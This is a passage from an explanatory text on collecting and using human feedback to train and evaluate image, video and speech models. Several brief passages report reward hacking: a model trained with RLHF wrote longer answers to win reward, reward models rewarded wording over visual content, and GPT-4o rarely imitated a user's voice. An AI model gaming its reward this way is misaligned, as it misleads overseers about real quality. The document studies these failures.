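Conversation and safety improved most, while scores on several perception tests barely changed. On MMHal, the average score rose substantially, but the hallucination rate did not fall. Results on other hallucination tests improved only slightly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result on high-resolution images to a shortage of such images in their data. They also froze the part of the model that encodes images, which likely contributed to the flat results because training could change how the model used visual information but not how it extracted it.

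GPT-4o graded the benchmarks that needed a judge. It had also written some of the answers in the training data, so part of the gain in conversation could reflect a style that GPT-4o rates highly. That explanation fits less well for the model's seven-point gain on OCRBench, which tests reading text.

The researchers also tested whether a model could improve without new human rankings. LLaVA-OV-7B wrote eight answers to each question, a reward model ranked them, and the researchers used the rankings to train LLaVA-OV-7B with DPO. Better reward models brought small gains, but training on the human-ranked data worked far better. But the comparison doesn't isolate the value of human judgment, because people had ranked answers from much stronger models. On some hard multiple-choice questions, all eight of LLaVA-OV-7B's answers were wrong, so even a perfect reward model would have had no correct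 answer to pick.

### When the reward model ignores the picture

If the preferred answers in the training data tend to be longer or contain certain phrases, a reward model can lower its loss by learning those patterns. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, removed the images to test the extent of this problem. They trained reward models on three public datasets: VLFeedback, whose preferences come from AI models; POVID, whose rejected answers contain deliberately added errors; and RLHF-V, which uses human preferences.

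When test questions came from the same dataset as the training data, the reward models picked the preferred answer 91.4% of the time on average. Models trained and tested on the text alone, without the images, were only 1.2 percentage points less accurate.

The problem became obvious when the researchers tested each reward model on the other two datasets. Average accuracy fell to 68.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The POVID model had a perfect score on its own data but scored 47.8% on one of the other datasets. POVID's added errors often brought in descriptions unrelated to the question, and the model had learned to penalize such descriptions whether or not they were true. This supports ByteDance's decision not to train its reward model on added errors. Meta's changes to single numbers leave fewer clues in the wording, although Meta hasn't published a test with the images removed.

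Length explained only part of the problem. Li and colleagues balanced the test sets so that chosen answers were neither longer nor shorter than rejected ones overall, and the text-only models still scored highly. They argue that labs can't simply clean such patterns out of their data, because even people can't spot many of them. Text patterns are also easier to learn than visual ones, since a picture contains a lot of fine detail and little of it bears on the answer.

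An early remedy was to give the reward model text describing the image. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, collected 10,000 comparisons for about 3,000 dollars and used them to train an open model called LLaVA-RLHF. Crowdworkers first chose the answer with fewer hallucinations, and considered helpfulness only if there was a tie. The resulting reward model sometimes missed hallucinations, so the researchers gave it facts about each image, such as five captions from an existing dataset. If an answer mentions a dog and none of the captions does, the reward model can use the mismatch as evidence of a hallucination.

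In Sun and colleagues' comparison, ordinary RLHF with a large reward model raised the score for general conversation from 86.3 to 93.4, but the score on a hallucination test stayed at 1.8. They found that the model had learned to get higher rewards by writing longer answers. With the extra facts from the captions, the conversation score reached 94.1 and the hallucination score 2.1. Their method also penalized wrong answers to questions with known answers, so the captions may not account for all of the improvement. Captions also help only with details they mention, and five descriptions of a street scene are unlikely to include the small print on a parking sign.

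Li and colleagues' remedy needs no captions. They train two reward models side by side, one with the images and one without, and use the text-only model to find the comparisons that require sight. Each comparison gets the weight

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{text-only loss}}{\text{full-model loss} + \text{text-only loss}}$$

Suppose the full model's loss on a comparison is 0.4. The weight is 0.2 if the text-only model has a low loss of 0.1 on the same comparison, and 0.75 if it gets the comparison badly wrong and has a loss of 1.2. Training therefore concentrates on comparisons where the wording doesn't reliably predict which response people prefer. The lab can discard the text-only model after training.

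This raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The researchers also had a model write 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score from the reward model. On MM-Vet, a broad test of visual abilities, the model scored 43.4 without this selection, 39.9 with selection by an ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V, and 44.5 with selection by the reweighted version.

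Zhang and colleagues instead used the reasons their annotators had written. Their reward model writes a critique of an answer before scoring it. On a test of 170 comparisons from their own dataset, accuracy was 75% without critiques, 79% when the model learned to write critiques like the annotators' notes, and 85% when GPT-4o had first expanded those notes. When the researchers gave the model the annotators' notes during the test itself, accuracy rose to 93%, which suggests that finding the error is harder than scoring an answer once the error is known.

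Critiques didn't help on every task. Accuracy on short image questions fell from 79% to 71%, although each category had only ten examples. The finished reward model beat GPT-4o on the researchers' own test, but on a different benchmark it averaged 50%, behind GPT-4o's 62%. As with Li and colleagues' datasets, good results on familiar data were a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

### Answers that software can check

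For some questions, a lab can do without a reward model. If a user asks for the total on a restaurant bill, the number of boats in a photograph or the value of a bar in a chart, software can compare the model's answer with the correct one and base the reward only on whether they match. This also saves money, because human comparisons of answers about images are expensive and good public reward models are scarce. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) gives both reasons for combining several kinds of reward instead of relying on a single reward model.

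For Llama 3, Meta had many questions that came with a correct answer but no explanation. It had the model write several answers with explanations for each question and kept those that reached the correct result. Some of the explanations were still wrong, more often on questions the model rarely got right, so Meta dropped answers to those questions. Raters also preferred some correct answers to others, so Meta used its reward model to choose the best of the remaining ones.

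ByteDance built such checks into reinforcement learning. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* describes a collection of more than a million science and mathematics problems with images. ByteDance removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that the model couldn't guess. It also had an earlier version of the model try each problem 16 times. It discarded problems that the model always got wrong, because they might have been faulty, and those it got right more than 75% of the time, because the model had little left to learn from them.

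ByteDance also removed problems that a model could solve from the text alone, or from the text and a caption. Exact checking doesn't prevent the failure Li and colleagues measured, because a model can still reach a correct answer without looking at the image, so the lab has to choose questions that require the image.

For other tasks, the answers were coordinates. When asked to locate an object, the model returned the corners of a box around it. The model's box rarely matches the correct one exactly, so researchers often measure their overlap by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and the model's is 20 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 0.67. One benchmark that ByteDance used for evaluation accepts an overlap of 0.5 or more.

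ByteDance made some of this material automatically. For a spot-the-difference task, it blanked out part of an image and had an image generator fill it in, which produced two nearly identical pictures and a record of where they differed. The model had to describe the differences and draw boxes around them. ByteDance also generated more than 20,000 visual puzzles with known solutions.

In training, ByteDance mixed these tasks with general requests that only a reward model could score. Both kinds of reward ran from 0 to 1, so the model could learn from them together. The model wrote four or eight answers to each checkable question but only one to each general request. To limit reward hacking, ByteDance applied a small penalty for moving away from the starting model on general requests. It applied no penalty on checkable questions, so that the model could explore more freely.

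Human preference still shaped the rewards for general requests, but ByteDance's reward model compared two answers directly and indicated the better one, instead of giving each a separate Bradley-Terry score. ByteDance ran each comparison in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer shown first. During reinforcement learning, the reward model also received a reference answer, which was either a known correct answer or the best of several from the fine-tuned model. Like Sun and colleagues' captions, the reference gave the reward model something besides the prose to compare with. ByteDance says its design was more robust than Bradley-Terry scoring but gives no figures.

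Neither the software nor the reward model scored the reasoning that the model wrote before its final answer. ByteDance did this so that the model could explore different ways of solving a problem. The model could therefore misread two figures on a bill, reach the right total by luck and receive full marks.

Software also can't determine how much detail a blind user wants in a description of a photograph, or whether an explanation of a chart suits someone who has never studied statistics. Even for the restaurant bill, a program can confirm that each friend owes €15.75 but not whether the answer should also mention that service is included. That depends on what people find helpful, which a lab learns from their choices.

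## Rating generated images and video

Unlike an answer about a photograph, a generated image can be checked only against its prompt, and a ten-word prompt leaves most of the image unspecified. Raters also have to notice faults that the prompt doesn't mention, such as a hand with six fingers, and weigh them against strengths such as a beautiful sky.

### Marking the flaws in a picture

A choice between two pictures doesn't record the rater's reasoning. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google, asked raters to write much of it down for *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*. Their dataset, RichHF-18K, contains detailed feedback on about 18,000 generated images.

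Liang and colleagues took their images from Pick-a-Pic, an open collection of pairs of generated images in which users of a web app chose the better image of each pair. Most of the images came from versions of Stable Diffusion. Liang and colleagues found that only about 10% of the images in Pick-a-Pic were free of distortions and implausible details, so in most pairs both images were probably flawed, and the user's choice doesn't show which flaws mattered.

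Raters for RichHF-18K first read the prompt and examined the image. They clicked on every spot that looked distorted or implausible, and used a second kind of point for spots that contradicted the prompt. Each point covered a disc with a radius of one-twentieth of the image's height, so a few clicks could cover a badly drawn arm. The researchers chose points because drawing boxes takes much longer. Raters then clicked on the words in the prompt that the image didn't reflect. They scored the image last, so that they would base their scores on the faults they had just marked, giving 1 to 5 each for plausibility, match with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality.

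The guidelines listed the faults to look for, including merged faces, extra limbs, misspelled text and heavy blur. Most of these counted only if the prompt hadn't asked for them. If an object was the wrong colour, raters marked the object in the image and the colour word in the prompt. If an object was missing, there was nowhere in the image to click, so they marked only the word for it in the prompt.

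Suppose the prompt is "a violinist in a green coat on a frozen lake". One picture is flawless except that the coat is blue. In another, the coat is green but the violinist's left hand merges with the violin. Many people would prefer the picture with the blue coat, and a preference comparison would record only that choice. With Liang and colleagues' scheme, raters would flag the blue coat in the first picture and the word "green" in its prompt, and place points on the hand in the second. Even if both pictures got the same overall score, the lab would know what to fix in each.

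The researchers trained 27 people for the task, and three of them rated each image. The work took about 3,000 hours, or a little over three minutes per image for each rater. The researchers averaged the scores, took a majority vote on the words, and merged the points into heatmaps that are brighter where more raters marked the image. All three raters gave the same score about 25% of the time, and their scores were within one point of each other about 85% of the time.

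The raters marked faces and hands more often than the researchers thought necessary. These parts did contain more mistakes than the rest of the images, but people also look at them more closely. The researchers treated this as a problem and regularly told raters to be less strict. That decision is debatable, because if users also look at the hands first, a heatmap with extra marks on hands may show what bothers people better than one made by checking every part of the image equally closely.

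The dataset is less varied than one might expect from its size. The researchers kept only English prompts of 3 to 20 words and chose mostly photorealistic images. They balanced the images across people, animals, objects, and indoor and outdoor scenes, but Pick-a-Pic consists largely of people, cats and dogs, which limited the variety.

### Using the marks to improve a generator

Liang and colleagues trained a model to predict the raters' marks and scores for new images. On test images, its predicted scores correlated with the human scores at 0.69 for plausibility, 0.60 for aesthetics and 0.47 for prompt match, where 1 is a perfect correlation. They also tested PickScore, a model other researchers had trained on the choices in Pick-a-Pic. Its scores correlated with the raters' scores at 0.35 for prompt match, but only 0.01 for plausibility.

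The comparison is a little unfair to PickScore, which was trained to rank images for the same prompt, not on these raters' scores. Still, a correlation of practically zero suggests that it learned very little about malformed hands from users' choices. Liang and colleagues' model had weaknesses too, finding only about a third of the prompt words that raters had flagged.

The researchers then used their feedback model to improve Muse, an image generator with a different design from Stable Diffusion. They used a language model to write 12,564 prompts and generated eight images for each with Muse. The feedback model scored every image for plausibility. For each prompt, the researchers kept the highest-scoring image if it passed a fixed threshold, and they fine-tuned Muse on these images.

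Six people then compared the original and fine-tuned versions on 100 new prompts without knowing which was which. They judged the fine-tuned version more plausible in 51.8% of comparisons and less plausible in 16.8%, and saw no difference in the rest. The gain is large, especially given that the human feedback was on images from other generators.

However, the six raters judged only plausibility, so it's unclear whether fine-tuning made Muse worse at following prompts or made its pictures duller. The threshold could also have skewed the training set towards easy subjects, because a prompt for an empty beach will usually produce an acceptable image, while all eight attempts at a crowded dance floor may fail.

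This experiment used only one of the four scores, so a simple plausibility rating might have been enough. The researchers used the marks separately, to repair images. Their model predicted where an image was flawed, and Muse made several versions by redrawing only those regions. The version with the highest predicted plausibility became the final image. Liang and colleagues show convincing examples but don't report how often the repair worked.

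### Training on preferences and rewards

Labs can also train image generators with versions of the methods they use for text. Many generators, including Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove a little of it at each step until an image is left. To train one, a lab adds noise to an existing image and has the model predict that noise. The model's error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise.

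DPO needs to know how probable an answer is according to the model. A language model calculates this word by word, but a diffusion model could arrive at the same image by countless routes, and adding them all up is impractical. The diffusion version of DPO therefore uses the error as a substitute, because a model that predicts the noise in an image well is usually more likely to generate images like it. In simplified form, the loss is

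$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\big(e_{\text{ref}}(x_w) - e(x_w)\big) - \big(e_{\text{ref}}(x_l) - e(x_l)\big)\right]\right)$$

- $x_w$ is the image that the rater chose and $x_l$ the one the rater rejected, both with noise added.
- $e(x)$ is the error of the model in training.
- $e_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the error of the reference model.
- $\beta$ and $\sigma$ have the same roles as in ordinary DPO.

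Suppose the reference model has an error of 0.50 on both images. After some training, the new model's error is 0.48 on the chosen image and 0.51 on the rejected one, so the bracket equals 0.03. With β set to 50 for this example, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20.

The loss depends only on the difference between the model's errors on the two images. If the error rose to 0.51 on the chosen image and 0.54 on the rejected one, the bracket would again be 0.03 and the loss would be just as low, although the model had become worse at both. A lab that watches only this loss could damage its generator without noticing, so it also has to look at the images the generator produces.

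In reward-guided training, the generator produces new images and a reward model scores them. The Muse experiment is a simple version, in which the generator is trained on only the best images. Reinforcement learning can also use the bad ones. *ImageDoctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Flow-GRPO, in which the generator produces a group of images for each prompt. The method subtracts the group's average score from each image's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are.

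For example, if four images score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, their average is 0.7 and their normalized scores are +1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. Training makes the steps that led to the best image more likely and those that led to the two worst less likely. A penalty can keep the generator from moving too far from its starting point, as in RLHF for text.

Flow-GRPO gives every part of an image the same reward. If a portrait scores badly because of one malformed ear, training also discourages the good background. Guo and colleagues tried to fix this by using RichHF-18K's marks to train a model, ImageDoctor, to predict the scores and heatmaps. They then used both predictions as rewards, so that flawed regions received lower rewards than sound ones.

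The method compares each region of an image with the region in the same position in the other images of the group. This works best when the images have similar layouts. Otherwise, it may compare a hand in one image with a patch of sky in another.

To test the rewards, Guo and colleagues trained a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with each one and scored the results using three automatic metrics. Higher is better in every column.

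| Reward used in training | ImageReward | CLIPScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.818 | 0.951 | 2.903 |
| PickScore | 1.002 | 0.941 | 2.940 |
| Liang and colleagues' model | 0.879 | 0.944 | 2.921 |
| ImageDoctor, scores only | 1.029 | 0.956 | 2.960 |
| ImageDoctor, scores and heatmaps | 1.100 | 0.969 | 3.000 |

The heatmaps improved all three results. But Liang and colleagues' model did worse than PickScore on two of the three metrics, even though it was trained on much more detailed feedback. This may be because ImageReward, like PickScore, was trained on people's preferences between whole images, so the two may score images similarly.

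ImageDoctor was trained on the same human marks as Liang and colleagues' model, but it started from a newer vision-language model and was also trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanations of the marked flaws. The same 3,000 hours of rating were apparently more useful for training a better model. Guo and colleagues report no human comparison of the trained generators, so the differences in the table might not be noticeable to people.

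It's mostly unknown which of these methods the big labs use. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT's image generation capabilities* (2025), OpenAI used RLHF with human experts to refine GPT-4o, which took over image generation in ChatGPT in March 2025. The article describes RLHF only in general terms, so the experts may have judged GPT-4o's text, its images or both.

OpenAI has since released several successors, most recently GPT Image 2.6 in November 2026. These models are autoregressive, meaning they build an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. They can give each piece a probability, so OpenAI could use ordinary DPO without the substitute that diffusion models need. Google has discontinued its Imagen series of diffusion models, and the model card for the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash Image gives no details of the human feedback used in training.

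### Comparing finished image generators

Google has published far more about how people rated Imagen 3, but it used these ratings to evaluate the model, not to train it. *Imagen 3* (2024) describes how raters compared images from six generators: Imagen 3, its predecessor Imagen 2, OpenAI's DALL·E 3, Midjourney v6 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. Google collected 366,569 ratings in 5,943 submissions from 3,225 raters of 71 nationalities.

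For most questions, Google used side-by-side comparisons because it's hard to get thousands of people to mean the same thing by a score of 4. The interface hid the generators' names and shuffled which output appeared on the left for every rating. Google then combined the comparisons between all pairs of generators into Elo scores.

Raters answered a separate question for each quality, so their judgment of one wouldn't influence their judgment of another. For overall preference, they saw the prompt and two images, and chose the one they would rather get from an image tool or said they were indifferent. For prompt match, Google asked which image "better captures the intent of the prompt" and told raters to ignore defects. For visual appeal, Google hid the prompt and asked which image was more appealing.

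When Google asked raters to compare image models, Imagen 3 led on overall preference and prompt match but came second to Midjourney v6 on visual appeal. A lab that trains on preferences also has to choose which question to ask, and its model will learn whichever quality the raters had in mind.

Google used a different method for long prompts, which averaged 136 words, because raters in pilot studies found it too hard to check every detail. Each prompt was a caption of a real photograph, so Google showed raters the photograph instead and asked which generated image matched its content better. This is much easier for raters, although they may penalize a model for leaving out something that is in the photograph but not in the caption. Imagen 3 won 63% of its comparisons with the second-best model.

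To test whether models could draw the right number of objects, Google had raters count the objects of a given kind in each image instead of comparing images. It then checked each count against the number in the prompt, which ranged from 1 to 10. Imagen 3 drew the right number 58.6% of the time, 12 percentage points more than DALL·E 3.

### How precise 2,500 ratings are

Each of Google's studies compared two generators on one question and one set of prompts, and consisted of 2,500 ratings. Google considered this a good trade-off between cost and reliability. If all the ratings were independent and the two generators were equally popular, the 95% margin of error would be

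$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{2500}} = 0.0196$$

or about two percentage points either way. A generator that won 53% of the ratings would therefore have a real lead, and one that won 51% might not.

But the ratings weren't independent, because Google spread them over a limited number of prompts. If one generator botches the picture for a certain prompt, 15 raters may all reject it. Their 15 ratings are good evidence about that picture but weak evidence about how the generator will do on other prompts. A standard correction multiplies the margin by

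$$\sqrt{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of ratings per prompt and $\rho$ measures how similar the ratings of the same prompt are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for complete agreement. Google doesn't report $\rho$, so the last column of this table assumes a value of 0.2.

| Prompt set | Prompts | Ratings per prompt | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | 1,600 | 1.6 | ±2.1 points |
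| DrawBench | 200 | 12.5 | ±3.6 points |
| DALL·E 3 Eval | 170 | 14.7 | ±3.8 points |

Collecting many ratings from each person also widens the margin of error. Each study had only about 50 raters, who each supplied about 50 ratings, or 2% of the total. Someone who loves saturated colours will bring that taste to all 50 ratings. Even a correlation of 0.02 between one person's ratings would raise the basic margin from 2 points to 2.8. Google limited this problem by letting each rater take part in at most 10% of its studies.

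Imagen 3's lead in overall preference was clearest on GenAI-Bench, which has by far the most prompts. On DALL·E 3 Eval, the four best generators were close together and Imagen 3 had only a slight edge. DALL·E 3 Eval has 170 prompts, so that edge could easily disappear on a different set.

### Choosing clips for a video generator

In 2024, Meta introduced Movie Gen, a family of models whose main video generator produces clips of up to 16 seconds. Meta pre-trained it on roughly a hundred million video clips, with captions written by a model. People did most of their work at the next stage, when they helped choose a small set of excellent clips for supervised fine-tuning. Meta selected the clips in four steps:

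1. Software applied strict limits on visual quality, motion and scene changes, and removed videos in which the subject was too small. This left a few million videos, with some subjects far more common than others.
2. Meta balanced the subjects. It searched for videos that matched a list of human actions and expressions, and staff picked a few attractive examples of each concept so that software could find similar ones.
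3. People went through the remaining videos by hand. They looked for natural or studio lighting from an angle, vivid colours, real movement and a steady camera, and rejected clutter, editing effects and overlaid text. They also cut each video down to its best part.
4. Annotators corrected captions that a version of Llama 3 had drafted. They fixed mistakes and added details about the camera, facial expressions, lighting and movement.

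Meta left the third step to people because software couldn't reliably recognize many of these qualities. The annotators taught the generator their preferences without ever comparing two outputs. If they consistently chose clips with soft sunlight from one side, the generator would learn to light its scenes that way. This method gives the generator no examples of bad lighting, whereas a preference comparison would include a rejected clip.

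The captions determine how well users can control the result. If the camera moves slowly towards a woman who starts to smile, but the caption mentions only a woman in a kitchen, the generator learns to associate kitchens with slow zooms and smiles. A user who asks for a slow zoom may then not get one. In a test with a smaller generator, Meta compared captions from a model that processed the whole video with captions assembled from three still frames. Raters preferred the whole-video captions 67% of the time and the still-frame captions 15% of the time. Training on the whole-video captions improved the match between prompts and videos, mostly because the generator followed descriptions of movement better.

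People also helped select the data for training Meta's prompt-expansion model. Most users type fewer than ten words, while the training captions averaged about 100, so Meta uses a language model to expand prompts before passing them to the generator. A large model wrote many expanded prompts, people selected the good ones, and Meta trained a smaller, faster model on these.

Raters compared Meta's video generator before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's net win rate, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, was 35 points for overall quality, 18 for the amount of motion and 10 for prompt match. Fine-tuning produced these gains without using preference comparisons. Meta then averaged the parameters of several fine-tuned models, because versions trained on different selections of clips had different strengths.

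Meta also fine-tuned another version of Movie Gen, which puts a person from a user's photograph into a video. Fine-tuning raised the net win rate for overall quality by 27 points, but the share of videos whose best frame resembled the person, according to raters, fell from 72% to 66%. Meta had chosen the fine-tuning clips for their beauty and varied movement, and these qualities apparently made it harder to preserve a face.

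For still images, Meta trained a version of Movie Gen on about a thousand pictures made by its own artists, rather than on pictures people had selected from a large collection.

### Asking raters about video

To evaluate Movie Gen, Meta showed raters two videos side by side and asked about one quality at a time. Raters picked the video that matched the prompt better and said whether the subject or the motion had decided it. They also judged whether objects stayed consistent from frame to frame, whether there was enough motion, whether the motion looked natural, and which video was better overall. Finally, they chose the more realistic video and the more attractive one, and gave reasons for both choices. Meta found that asking for reasons made raters agree with each other more often.

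The separate questions about motion are useful because a generator can avoid mistakes, such as extra limbs, by hardly moving anything. Meta therefore had raters reward more motion even if it looked distorted, and judge naturalness separately. Meta's Movie Gen beat Kling 1.5, a Chinese generator, by 13.5 points on consistency but lost by 10 on amount of motion, and the two were roughly equal in overall quality. With a single question, Meta would not have seen that the generators had opposite weaknesses.

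Meta took a majority vote of three raters on prompt match and visual quality, and of six on realism and attractiveness, which it considered more subjective. If each rater has a 70% chance of picking the video that most people would prefer, and nobody calls a tie, three raters will pick the wrong video 22% of the time. Six will do so only 7% of the time, but they will split evenly 19% of the time. The extra votes mostly replace wrong choices with even splits, which is reasonable when two videos are about equally attractive.

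Meta used 1,003 prompts to evaluate Movie Gen and estimated how much the rating process would make the results vary. For overall quality, the standard deviation was about 5 points, and Meta called a result significant only if it exceeded two standard deviations. Movie Gen's 8-point lead over OpenAI's Sora was therefore not significant.

The comparison with Sora was also complicated because OpenAI hadn't yet released the model. Meta could use only the videos that OpenAI had published, which were probably some of its best. To make the comparison fairer, Meta generated five videos for each of OpenAI's prompts and had a person choose one. Five was a guess, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how many attempts each published video had taken. Meta also reduced the resolution of its own videos to match its competitors', since raters might otherwise have preferred the sharper picture.

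Human ratings on this scale are expensive, and Meta looked at whether software could replace them. It found that two common automatic metrics didn't track human scores for video quality. One was the Fréchet Video Distance, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real videos. Such a metric can miss brief errors that a person sees at once, such as a cup passing through a table.

The generator's error on unseen videos was a much simpler measure and more helpful during training. Raters tended to prefer newer checkpoints as this error fell, so Meta could use it to follow progress between human evaluations. Meta couldn't use it to compare its generator with another company's, because the errors of models with different designs aren't comparable.

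Some automatic metrics did better on still images. In *Imagen 3*, Google reports that CLIP, a popular measure of how well an image fits its prompt, ranked the generators in the wrong order in most cases. A newer metric based on Gemini agreed with human ratings 80% of the time.

### Marking flaws in video

Meta's raters gave reasons for their choices but didn't mark the faulty frames. *GeneVA* (Kang, Silva and colleagues, 2025), a university project, extended error marking to video, using 16,356 clips from Sora and two other generators. Raters had to watch each clip to the end before they could mark flaws. For each flaw, they chose a category, such as shape, motion or physics, and described the flaw in their own words. They could also draw a box around it. If they drew one in the first and last affected frames, software added the boxes in between. After marking up to five flaws, they rated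 the clip from 1 to 7 for visual quality and for how well it matched the prompt.

The limit of five kept raters to flaws an ordinary viewer would notice. However, almost every clip had only one rater, so no majority vote could remove careless marks or unusual opinions. RichHF-18K used three raters for each still image.

Clips that didn't match their prompts also got lower scores for visual quality. For the generator Pika, the average was 3.6 for mismatched clips and 4.3 for the others. The mismatched clips may have looked worse, since a prompt that is hard for a generator can ruin both the content and the picture. But raters saw the prompt throughout, and their disappointment that a clip left out something in the prompt could have lowered their scores for its visual quality. Google avoided this problem in its test of visual appeal by hiding the prompt.

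Kang and colleagues also trained a model to find the flaws automatically, with little success. Even when they required only a loose overlap with the raters' boxes, its average precision, a combined measure of missed flaws and false alarms, was 13%. Clips with larger marked areas tended to get lower quality scores, but the correlation was weak, at −0.26 overall and −0.13 for Sora. A flaw that covers very few pixels, such as a foot sliding across the floor for half a second, can still be what a viewer remembers about a clip.

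## Recording and judging speech

A spoken reply can go wrong in half a second, and a transcript may not show it. Suppose a user says "Move my appointment to, um, Thursday" and the assistant starts talking at the "um". Every word of its reply may be sensible, but the assistant has cut the user off. A transcript also looks the same whether the assistant announces a cancelled flight in a sympathetic or cheerful voice. Labs that build voice models therefore need recordings and transcripts of people talking, performances that show how an answer should sound, and judgments from people who have listened to the answers.

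### The voices in GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, handles text, images and sound in one neural network, so it can answer speech with speech without a separate transcription step. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company created preset voices with voice actors and used them in the "ideal completions" for post-training, the spoken equivalent of written example answers. Each example included a sample of one voice and an ideal answer in that voice.

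OpenAI doesn't say whether the actors performed these answers or software generated them from other recordings. An actor reading an answer aloud decides where to pause and which word to stress, and a synthetic answer may lack those human choices.

In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o answered in an imitation of the user's voice. The preset voices helped with this problem too, and OpenAI also added a classifier that stops the answer if the output doesn't match the chosen voice. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. About 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false.

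OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a diverse set of voices for the user's side of the conversation so that the model would respond in the same way to different speakers. OpenAI doesn't report how many people supplied the voices or how much they recorded.

To test the result, OpenAI used 27 English voice samples from two data campaigns, with speakers of different genders from a wide range of countries. OpenAI's text-to-speech system, Voice Engine, imitated these voices to read existing test questions to GPT-4o. On four tests of knowledge and common sense, GPT-4o did marginally worse with these voices than with three of OpenAI's preset voices, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI also found no overall difference in what the model refused to do.

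Every voice read the same words, so differences in phrasing couldn't affect the scores. But real users hesitate, talk over each other and call from noisy streets, and OpenAI acknowledges that synthetic questions may not capture this. An average over 27 voices can also hide much worse performance on one of them. If GPT-4o scored 10 points lower for a single speaker, the average would fall by less than 0.4 points.

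### Training a model not to recognize people

Refusals that GPT-4o had learned from text mostly carried over to speech, but the problem of recognizing someone by voice doesn't arise in text. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify a speaker by voice while still identifying the source of famous quotes. For example, the model should name Abraham Lincoln when a stranger recites "four score and seven years ago", but refuse to name a celebrity who reads out a shopping list.

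| Request | Early GPT-4o | Released GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Model should refuse to identify the speaker | 0.83 correct | 0.98 correct |
| Model should answer | 0.70 correct | 0.83 correct |

GPT-4o improved on both rows, so it had become better at telling requests it should refuse from requests it should answer. A model that had only become more reluctant to answer would have improved on the top row but got worse on the bottom one. GPT-4o still failed on 17% of the requests it should have answered. OpenAI doesn't say how many training examples the improvement took or whether people wrote them.

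OpenAI made a similar distinction for questions about the speaker. GPT-4o should refuse to guess how intelligent someone is, but it may say that a person sounds British if it hedges the answer. Its accuracy in following this distinction rose from 0.60 to 0.84.

### Transcribers and actors for Llama 3

Meta's 2024 speech experiments with Llama 3 used far more human transcription, but people contributed little to the spoken conversations. Meta left the language model unchanged, attaching a speech encoder for input and using a separate text-to-speech system for output.

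| Purpose | Data | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the sounds of speech | 15 million hours | Recordings without labels |
| Speech recognition | 230,000 hours in 34 languages | Manual transcription |
| Speech translation | 90,000 hours | Existing translations and machine translation |
| Spoken dialogue | 85,000 hours | Machine-written replies to recorded speech, and text examples read by software |
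| Rhythm, pitch and loudness | 50,000 hours | Professional voice actors in studios |

A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 115 years just to listen to the transcribed recordings once. Meta doesn't say how much of this work it commissioned and how much came from existing collections.

For 60,000 of the 85,000 hours of dialogue, Meta gave the language model a transcript of what a person had said and used its reply as the example answer. This was a cheap way to make the speech model answer like the text model. But the language model received only the transcript, so it would have written the same reply to "I'm fine" whether the speaker was laughing or in tears. The examples could therefore teach the speech model little about responding to tone.

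To improve how Llama 3 sounded, Meta used the actors' recordings to train a model that predicts the length, pitch and loudness of each speech sound. Raters who listened to samples preferred this model to a simpler one 60% of the time, and to another that could read the whole text in advance 63.6% of the time. Meta doesn't report how many raters took part. It used these comparisons only for evaluation, and reports no preference comparisons of speech for training.

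### Separating timing from tone

Older voice assistants relied largely on silence to time their replies. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, for example, waited for the user to stop talking, so it could mistake a pause for the end of a turn. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a newer, "full-duplex" model, which listens and speaks at the same time. Many times a second, it has to choose whether to keep talking, stay silent, interrupt or murmur "mhmm". Such a model can learn good timing, which makes people's judgments of timing more valuable.

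Judgments of speech are hard to separate from opinions about the voice. *DiffuPlex* (2026), a paper on speeding up full-duplex models, describes two evaluations on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In one, raters scored dialogues from 1 to 5 on how well the assistant stopped, listened and responded when a user interrupted it. They had to ignore accents, background noise and how pleasant the voice sounded. In the other, they judged pronunciation, rhythm and audio faults but ignored speaking style and their own taste in voices.

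Raters have to hear a model's voice to judge the timing of its speech, so researchers have to rely on instructions to ignore how the voice sounds. A rater who finds the voice irritating may still be quicker to fault the model for interrupting.

Sometimes a third person interrupts, and the assistant has to judge whether the remark affects the user's request. If a user asks for a pancake recipe and someone else says there are no eggs, the assistant should change the recipe, but it should carry on if that person is talking to someone else about something unrelated. *Still Between Us* (2026) describes a model trained to make this distinction. In one test, 100 people each evaluated four scenarios. In a separate comparison, raters preferred the trained model's responses 60.5% of the time and those of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the model it started from, 28.0% of the time.

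### Comparing spoken answers in everyday use

In *Voice Showdown*, Gosai, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected preferences from people who were already using a voice model for their own purposes. The researchers work at Scale AI, the data vendor that helped supply contractors for InstructGPT. Users of Scale AI's chat platform, ChatLab, talk to a model of their choice. On fewer than 5% of spoken prompts, the platform gives them two answers from different models and asks which is better.

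Users have to hear at least three seconds of each answer before they vote, and they can vote for a tie. They then say what was wrong with the losing answer: the model misheard them, the answer was inadequate or the answer sounded worse. Three seconds is enough to notice an unpleasant voice but not a mistake at the end of a long answer.

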